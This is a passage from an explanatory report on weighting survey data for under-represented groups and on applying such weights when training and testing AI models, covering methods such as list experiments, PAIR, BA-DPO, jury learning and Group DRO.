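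With weights, the estimate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 75% = 52.5%, which is 1.5 points too high. Without them, it is 0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 75% = 50.5%, half a point too low. Weighting triples the error because it gives five times as much influence to wrong answers.

Let d be the group's true support minus everyone else's, in percentage points. Weighting leaves an error of 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points, whatever d is. Without weights, the error is

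−0.08d + 0.3

The shortage of minority respondents contributes −0.08d, and the mismeasured answers, with 2% of the total weight, contribute 0.02 × 15 = 0.3.

| True difference d (points) | Error with weights | Error without weights |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| −15 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 0 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| 10 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 22.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 30 | +1.5 | −2.1 |

Weighting therefore reduces the error only if the group's true support is more than 22.5 points above or 15 points below everyone else's.

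Researchers don't know d, but they can see the measured gap, which is 25 points in this example. With these population and sample shares, weighting makes the estimate worse if more than 40% of the measured gap is measurement error. Here the error is 15 points, or 60%. Researchers would need some outside evidence about the size of the error, but they may find it easier to judge whether more than 40% of a gap could be error than to guess the true gap.

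This isn't a good argument for leaving samples unweighted. The unweighted figure is closer only because the shortage of minority respondents happens to offset most of the error in their answers, and on another question the two errors could add up. The minority's own figure is also 15 points too high with or without weights. Recruiting more minority respondents wouldn't help by itself either, because if they made up 10% of the sample, the error would be 1.5 points without any weights. The researchers need better answers from the group before they give it more influence.

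### Asking in a different way

A list experiment lets people reveal a sensitive view without stating it. Researchers randomly split respondents in half. Those in the first half see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. Those in the second half do the same with those four statements plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

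Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly. In China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported in 2019 that four measures of support for the regime were each about 25 points lower in list experiments than in direct questions. So people's reluctance to be candid can distort survey answers much more under one authoritarian government than under another.

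List experiments assume that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the others. They also don't protect anyone who agrees with all five statements, since a count of five reveals that the person agrees with the sensitive one. Their greatest drawback is imprecision, because the harmless statements add noise. If the count of harmless statements has a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment with 1,000 people has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a direct question. With 20 people from a minority, the standard error would be 47 points, too large for the estimate to be useful.

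Anchoring vignettes address differences in how people use a scale. Respondents rate themselves and a few fictional people. Suppose two parents each rate their own strictness as 4 out of 5, then read about a mother who expects her son to obey but lets him argue. The first parent rates her 5 and the second rates her 3. Relative to this mother, the second parent is stricter than the first, despite their identical self-ratings.

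In 2004 Gary King and colleagues published a comparison of how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, but the order reversed when the researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of fictional characters in a shared set of short stories, called vignettes. The method assumes that people judge the characters by the standard they apply to themselves, and that everyone understands the stories in the same way. A bad translation can make the second assumption false. Vignettes also lengthen the interview, and they don't correct the answers of people who are afraid to tell the truth.

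### Reaching people through their own networks

Some groups have no register to sample from, and crowdwork platforms may have few members in an entire country, as Agarwal and colleagues found in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997, finds participants through the group's contacts. Researchers interview a few members and give each a few coupons to pass on to other members. Those recruits take part and receive coupons in turn, and participants are paid both for answering and for recruiting. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses the method to interview people who inject drugs.

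People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers weight each answer by the inverse of the person's number of contacts:

estimate = sum of (answer ÷ contacts) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ contacts)

Suppose a survey of migrants has 60 recruits with 20 contacts each, and 24 of these recruits agree with a statement. Another 40 recruits have five contacts each, and 28 of these recruits agree. The unweighted share who agree is 52%. Weighting each recruit by one divided by their number of contacts gives (24/20 + 28/5) ÷ (60/20 + 40/5), or 62%.

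This is the same idea as weighting by known chances of selection, but the chances now rest on assumptions. The whole group has to be connected, because migrants who know no other migrants will never receive a coupon. People also have to pass on coupons more or less at random and report their contacts accurately.

In a study published in 2012, Nicky McCreesh and colleagues tested the method in rural Uganda, where they already had data on all the male heads of household in the study villages. Their sample of 927 men included too few who were younger or better off, and the weights failed to correct this. Depending on the method and sample size, only 50% to 74% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true figure. Researchers can still use the method to learn which views exist in a hidden group, but they should treat its percentages with caution.

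### Local languages and local questions

Interviewing people in their own language includes those who would otherwise drop out and saves others from guessing at unfamiliar words. The Philippine survey, part of a large international project, was conducted in seven languages. Adding languages is expensive because each one needs translators, tests and trained interviewers. Researchers also have to assume that the versions are equivalent, but the Estonian experiment suggests that they may not be, even for people who speak both languages well. People may be more at ease discussing politics with an interviewer from their own community, but less candid about breaking its rules.

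Some questions measure a population badly because they ask about something that matters to the researchers but not to the people answering. Designing questions with the community can correct this. New Zealand's statistics agency first ran Te Kupenga, a survey of Māori wellbeing, in 2013. It asks about topics such as family ties, Māori customs and the use of the Māori language, which a general questionnaire might barely cover.

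This approach assumes that the people who help with the design know what the rest of the community cares about. A panel of elders might overlook what matters to young people in cities. Questions written for one group may also have no equivalent for anyone else, so researchers can't use them to measure how far the group differs from the rest of the population. Researchers can include some shared questions for comparison, as long as they test how the group understands them.

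### Reporting a group that cannot be estimated

If none of these remedies is available, researchers have to decide what to publish. In a sample of 1,000, the hypothetical minority has 20 respondents, 75% of whom support the proposal. Sampling error alone gives a margin of about ±19 points. Suppose the researchers also believe the question overstates the group's support by between 0 and 25 points. The group's support could then be anywhere from 31% to 94%. This range allows for both errors but doesn't even show whether most members support the proposal, so publishing no figure would be clearer.

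The US National Center for Health Statistics, for example, withholds a percentage if it rests on fewer than 30 people or if its 95% interval is at least 30 points wide. The minority's figure fails both tests. But such rules account only for sampling error. With 2,000 respondents from the minority, the figure would easily pass both tests and still be 15 points too high.

Researchers can often give a useful range for the whole population even when they can't describe the minority. If they assume nothing about the minority, its support could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Everyone else's support is 50%, so the overall figure lies between 45% and 55%, apart from sampling error. If they assume the measured 75% overstates the minority's support by at most 25 points, the range narrows to between 50% and 52.5%. The true figure of 51% lies in both ranges.

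Leaving a group blank takes some discipline, because MRP and language models can both produce a figure for a group that nobody interviewed. Someone who downloads the results may not notice which figures aren't based on interviews. In the Chinese survey, the missing 2% could change a national percentage by at most 2 points. But the results contain no evidence about the values of people in Tibet and Xinjiang, so the survey's target population is accurately described as adults in the rest of mainland China.

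## Using weighted answers to train and test AI models

A language model trained on survey answers will reply to members of a group even when researchers could leave that group's results out of a published table for lack of data. Developers can use sampling weights in training to give under-represented people more influence, but the weights don't always work as they do in a survey.

### Three ways to apply a weight

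Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the answers in the data. Normally every answer counts equally. With weights, the quantity to reduce becomes

weighted loss = sum of (weight × loss on that answer) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose a very simple model gives a single probability, p, that an adult in the invented town would put obedience before independence. The usual loss is −log p for each person who would and −log(1 − p) for each person who wouldn't, and the total is lowest when p equals the share who would. That share is 52% without weights and 61% with the weights of 0.5 and 1.75, the same figures as in the survey.

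Developers already use weighted losses for other purposes. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a language model with each example weighted by its quality, up to a maximum of 1. Quality weights can counteract population weights if people who are underrepresented in a dataset tend to write in a style that gets low quality scores.

Developers can also leave the loss unchanged and draw examples with larger weights more often. *XDoGE* (2025) uses this method for languages, so if a language has a large weight but few texts, those texts appear several times in training. A third option is to copy examples, so that an answer with a weight of 2 appears twice.

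Weighting the loss and drawing examples more often are equivalent if each training step uses all the data. But most training uses small batches, and *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) proves that a weighted loss then makes the steps noisier than drawing examples more often does. Suppose a minority gave 2% of the answers and should have 10% of the influence. If batches of 32 answers are drawn at random, 52% contain none from the minority, so a weighted loss concentrates its influence in occasional large updates. If the minority's answers make up 10% of the draws instead, only 3% of batches have none, though the model still learns about the minority from the same few people.

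### PAIR

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, used copies to correct a skewed pool of annotators. Their method starts from the post-stratification weight, multiplies every weight by a constant K, and adds copies of each person's labels:

extra copies = round(K × population share ÷ sample share) − 1

In their example, half the population is type A and half is type B, but each text has labels from six type A and three type B annotators. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 for type A and 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5 for type B. Multiplying both by K = 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each type B label gets one extra copy and both types have six labels. By Kish's formula, these 12 labels are equivalent to only eight independent ones.

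The choice of K affects the rounding error. In the invented town, setting K to 2 turns the weights into 1 and 3.5, and rounding 3.5 up to 4 gives non-graduates 73% of the data instead of 70%. Setting K to 4 gives exactly 2 and 7, but makes the dataset four times as long.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 English-language tweets. For each tweet, 15 people had already judged whether it was offensive and whether it was hate speech. The researchers randomly kept 12 of the 15 judgements and treated the share who said yes as the tweet's true score. Then they simulated the two types of annotator. Type A's chance of calling a tweet offensive was a set amount below the true score, and type B's was the same amount above it. They tried amounts from 5 to 30 percentage points. The last column of the table shows how far the average label should move when the amount is 30 points, ignoring tweets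 whose chances would fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

| Training data | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Expected shift in the average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | None |
| Three type B labels removed | 6 | 3 | −10 points |
| Three type A labels then added | 9 | 3 | −15 points |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | None |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each version, then compared its predicted probabilities with the true scores for 500 tweets kept out of training. For offensive language, the average gap after PAIR was about the same as with representative data, and it did not grow as the difference between the two types increased. With both unbalanced datasets, the gap was larger and grew with that difference.

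PAIR made little difference to the F1 score, which measures only whether the model's yes/no verdicts are right. A 10-point drop in a tweet's score, unless the true score is between 50% and 60%, leaves the verdict unchanged. A developer who checked only verdicts could therefore miss the skew, though it would matter to a website that hides posts scoring above, say, 80%.

The results for hate speech, which made up about 17% of the labels, were unclear. PAIR did not improve either measure, and over part of the range the representative data matched the true scores worst. The simulation itself may explain some of this. If 10% of people call a tweet hateful, and the simulation puts type B 30 points above that figure and type A 30 points below it, type B's chance is 40% but type A's can't go below zero. The balanced pool then averages 20%, twice the true score, while the unbalanced pool of six type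 A and three type B labels averages 13%. On tweets that divided the original annotators, where this problem doesn't arise, PAIR improved the match for offensive language and showed signs of doing so for hate speech.

These conditions are favourable for any weighting method, because Eckman and colleagues created the annotators' biases, knew each annotator's type, and made type the only cause of the difference. With real annotators, developers would have to guess which characteristics matter and find a benchmark for them. If they chose age but the disagreement came from religion, PAIR would copy the wrong people's labels.

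### When weights lose their effect

Eckman and colleagues trained for five passes through the data. Byrd and Lipton (2018) showed in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that much longer training can wipe out the effect of weights. Weights determine which errors a simple model makes, because it can't fit all its data. But a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no errors for the weights to influence.

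Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs and gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had identical weights but different random starting points.

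The effect of weights can take a long time to fade, especially when the weights are extreme. When Byrd and Lipton used extreme weights to fine-tune BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, its classifications took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually stop after three or four, so weights can still matter in ordinary fine-tuning. But their effect depends on when training stops, and a weight of 2 no longer means that an answer counts twice.

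*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal explanation, and *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple version of it. Long training brings a linear classifier to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Giving a data point a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it, and since repeating a point doesn't move it, the boundary stays the same. Copying labels, as PAIR does, therefore doesn't protect against this problem.

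Methods that change the weights during training have the same weakness. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved this for linear models and very wide networks in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. In their analysis, regularisation, a common safeguard that penalises large values inside the model, helps only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data significantly worse. Byrd and Lipton found that one form of regularisation restored some of the effect of weights and another did not. They also found that removing some of one animal's photographs from the training data clearly changed a network's classifications. They suggest discarding examples might therefore be an alternative to weighting when data is plentiful, but they did not test it as a way to correct a skewed dataset.

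Wang and colleagues found that a different loss function can restore the effect of weights even in networks that fit all their training data. It improved accuracy by up to 9% over the standard weighted loss. However, their theory supports cubing the usual weight, so a class outnumbered ten to one would get a weight of 1,000. Such a weight is a tuning setting and no longer corresponds to a group's share of the population. More recently, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) pointed to stopping training early. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that larger models respond less to weights than smaller ones.

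Most of these results concern data with one label per example. Value datasets often contain conflicting answers to the same question, which should make the effect of weights more likely to last. If seven of 12 annotators call a tweet offensive and five don't, a model that sees only the text can't fit all 12 labels, however large it is. Its loss is lowest when it predicts the weighted share of annotators who call the tweet offensive, so the weights still affect its prediction. Disagreement has this effect only when people judge the same text. When Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of their photographs the wrong label, the networks fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect.

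PRISM's participants wrote their own messages, so most messages have ratings from only one person, and a large model could in principle memorise every rating. This risk is lower with DICES, which has dozens of judgements per conversation. With either kind of data, developers can check for memorisation by comparing the trained model's predictions with the weighted answers of people kept out of training.

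### Biases that annotators share

No set of weights can correct a bias that every annotator shares. Ratings alone can't even show that it is a bias, as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model to favour the answers people preferred. Their version adds a number θ for each annotator, which measures how much that person favours answers with a chosen attribute, such as length. The log-odds that the annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 are then

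quality of answer 1 − quality of answer 2 + θ × (attribute of answer 1 − attribute of answer 2)

where the attribute is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose three annotators compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they draw on religious faith. They prefer the religious answer 62%, 73% and 82% of the time, which correspond to log-odds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Perhaps faith adds nothing to an answer's quality, and the annotators' biases are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. But we would expect the same choices if faith added 1.0 to the quality and their biases were −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

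If enough annotators judged the same comparisons, the ratings therefore determine how biased the annotators are relative to one another. They don't determine the offset common to all annotators, so developers have to set it. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute as common as it was before preference training, but developers can instead choose a target, such as having the attribute in half of all answers. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision.

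In one test, a model's answers were signed with men's or women's names, and 60 simulated annotators favoured the women's names on average. Ordinary DPO raised the share of women's names from about half to 96%. Across this and a similar test with names associated with race, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift. With 227 real annotators who tended to favour longer answers, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that ordinary DPO added.

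A preference for religious answers may be what a value dataset is supposed to record, and declaring it a bias would remove it from the model. It differs in this way from a preference for answers signed by women, which hardly anyone would defend.

### Panels that choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how much it matters whose ratings developers rely on. They drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched American sample and found the language model that each panel rated highest. They then measured how well that model would suit the whole sample if everyone had to use it, based on its average rating and how often participants scored it highest when they saw it alongside three others.

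Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the whole sample badly. Panels of 100 men chose worse models for the whole sample than representative panels of 100 people did. Panels drawn from one group tended to leave people outside that group worse off.

Panels of 100 white people made choices that suited the sample as a whole better than those of representative panels, but suited non-white people worse. This can happen in a hypothetical population where white people make up 75% and rate model X 2 points above model Y on average, while everyone else rates Y 4 points above X. The population average favours X by 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5 points. If individual differences between the two ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a representative panel of 100 picks Y by chance about 43% of the time, and an all-white panel about 25%. The all-white panel therefore picks X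 more often, which gives a better result for the population on average but a worse one for non-white people.

The model that people chose most often was their top choice only 45% of the time when they saw it with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The panels chose among 21 models from 2023, each told to keep its answers under about 50 words, so the exact percentage is weak evidence about current models.

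### Whose values a weight counts

Weights adjust a sample to match a target population, which someone has to choose. Suppose country A has 1,400 million people, of whom 70% support a rule for how AI models should behave and 20% use chatbots. Country B has 330 million people, of whom 40% support the rule and 60% use chatbots. Country C has 70 million people, of whom 30% support the rule and 50% use chatbots. In each country, chatbot users hold the same views as everyone else.

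| Invented example: what the weights follow | Large country's weight | Middle country's weight | Small country's weight | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 78% | 18% | 4% | 63% |
| Number of chatbot users | 55% | 39% | 7% | 56% |
| Equal countries | 33% | 33% | 33% | 47% |
| More weight for smaller countries | 11% | 41% | 48% | 39% |

Every row uses the same answers, but support ranges from a clear majority to a clear minority. The fourth row subtracts each country's population share from 100% and rescales the results to add up to 100%. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) compares the approaches in the first, third and fourth rows for combining the predicted opinions of demographic groups.

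The choice also affects how researchers test models. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares people's survey answers with those of language models, using equal numbers from each country. It omits population-size weights because they would make the result a figure for Europe's population, which wasn't the aim. It also tests weights that correct the mix of people, but these hardly change the results. Respondents' characteristics explain 19% of the variation in human answers without these weights and 18% with them, compared with about 70% of the variation in the models' answers either way.

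The case for users is that they have to live with a model's answers and know from experience what is useful. Meta's Community Alignment based most of its recruitment targets on users of generative AI. The main objection is that a product's design partly determines who uses it. Zhou and colleagues argue that relying on current users builds the preferences of a tech-savvy group into models, which may then continue to put other people off. They compare this with seatbelts, which manufacturers tested mainly on male bodies and which still protect women less well. The mix of users also changes quickly, so weights based on it soon go out of date.

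**Counting all adults** equally follows the principle of one person, one vote, and a census provides the benchmark. It also includes people who don't use AI but may be affected by it. But many adults have never thought about how a chatbot should behave. In the Pew Research Center survey that Zhou and colleagues cite, 20% of Americans had never heard of ChatGPT. Counting only adults also leaves out teenagers, many of whom use chatbots. For a model available worldwide, someone has to decide whether to count adults in one country or in every country.

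**Affected people** may differ from both typical users and typical adults. When an employer uses a model to screen job applications, the recruiter is the user, but the applicants have more to lose. Giving the applicants more weight seems fair, but no census lists the people a model affects. Developers would have to decide whom to include and how much weight each person's stake should get, and they could easily choose in their own favour.

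**Equal weights for groups** prevent a large country or religion from outvoting all the small ones. In the invented example, however, one person in the small country counts as much as 20 people in the large one. The result also depends on where the borders are. If the large country split into two countries with identical views, average support would rise from 47% across three countries to 52.5% across four.

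The right choice of weights depends on the purpose. Equal weights suit a question about how cultures differ, and population weights suit a claim about what most people want. Developers can at least publish the result under several sets of weights, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on them. Petrova and colleagues do something similar by ranking models overall and separately by age, ethnicity and politics.

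### Juries and the worst-off group

A minority can be outvoted even when the weights are correct. Suppose a model can give answer X or answer Y to a sensitive question. The majority, 90% of the population, rates X at 80 and Y at 60. The minority, the other 10%, rates X at 20 and Y at 60 but supplied only 2% of the ratings. Correct weights raise the minority's share to 10%, which lowers X's average rating from 78.8 to 74, still above Y's 60.

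| Hypothetical example | Score for X | Score for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the unweighted ratings | 78.8 | 60 | X |
| Average weighted to the population | 74 | 60 | X |
| Equal weight for each group | 50 | 60 | Y |
| Score in the worst-off group | 20 | 60 | Y |

Weighting raises the minority's influence fivefold, but the outcome stays the same because the minority would need more than a third of the total weight to change it. Whether X is the right choice is a moral question. Majority rule may be fair when the answers differ in tone, but much less fair when X insults the minority's religion.

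Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets developers set each group's influence directly. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label a new text. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, such as how many of its 12 members should come from a minority group. The software draws many such juries from the annotators and combines their predicted verdicts. In a field test, the juries practitioners chose changed 14% of classifications.

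In the hypothetical example, a 12-person jury with one minority member would still give X the higher average, while a jury with five would favour Y. Developers can see and change the jury's composition without collecting new data or retraining the model. But a jury can include only the kinds of people who annotated the data. If the minority has only three annotators, the same three will fill all its seats, and they may not be typical of the minority.

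Other methods train a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF, published by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, infers groups from people's preferences and maximises the lowest group's expected score. Group-robust preference optimisation, published the same year by Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues, needs to know the groups in advance. It shifts weight during training towards those with the worst results. Zhai and colleagues give the rule used by an earlier method of this kind, Group DRO:

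new group weight ∝ old group weight × e^(ν × group's loss)

where ν sets the speed. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.8, setting ν to 1 gives the second group 60% of the weight after one step. The shift continues until the losses are equal or the model can't reduce the larger one any further.

These methods don't require anyone to choose population shares, but their results depend heavily on how the groups are defined. A small group inside a larger one gets no protection unless the developers list it or the software finds it. Dividing people into smaller groups creates a different problem, because some group will look badly off by chance. Suppose 20 groups of ten raters all have the same true average of 60, with a standard deviation of 25 points between individuals. The lowest group's average will typically be about 45, and the method will give that group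 extra weight even though it is no worse off than the others. A group that rates more harshly than others would also look worse off than it is.

Tests of worst-group methods on people's preferences are still scarce, and the ones in Ferrara and colleagues' paper are not encouraging. Group DRO removed only 4–18% of the simulated annotators' bias towards certain names. This was a hard test because Group DRO is meant for disagreements between groups, and the annotators mostly shared the bias. A second method, which had to find the groups itself, put 54–58 of the 60 simulated annotators into one group, although the simulation contained three groups of 20. If a method merges a minority with the majority in this way, maximising the lowest group's score does not protect the minority. Ferrara and colleagues wrote their own versions of both methods to compare with BA-DPO, so other researchers might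 get better results from them.
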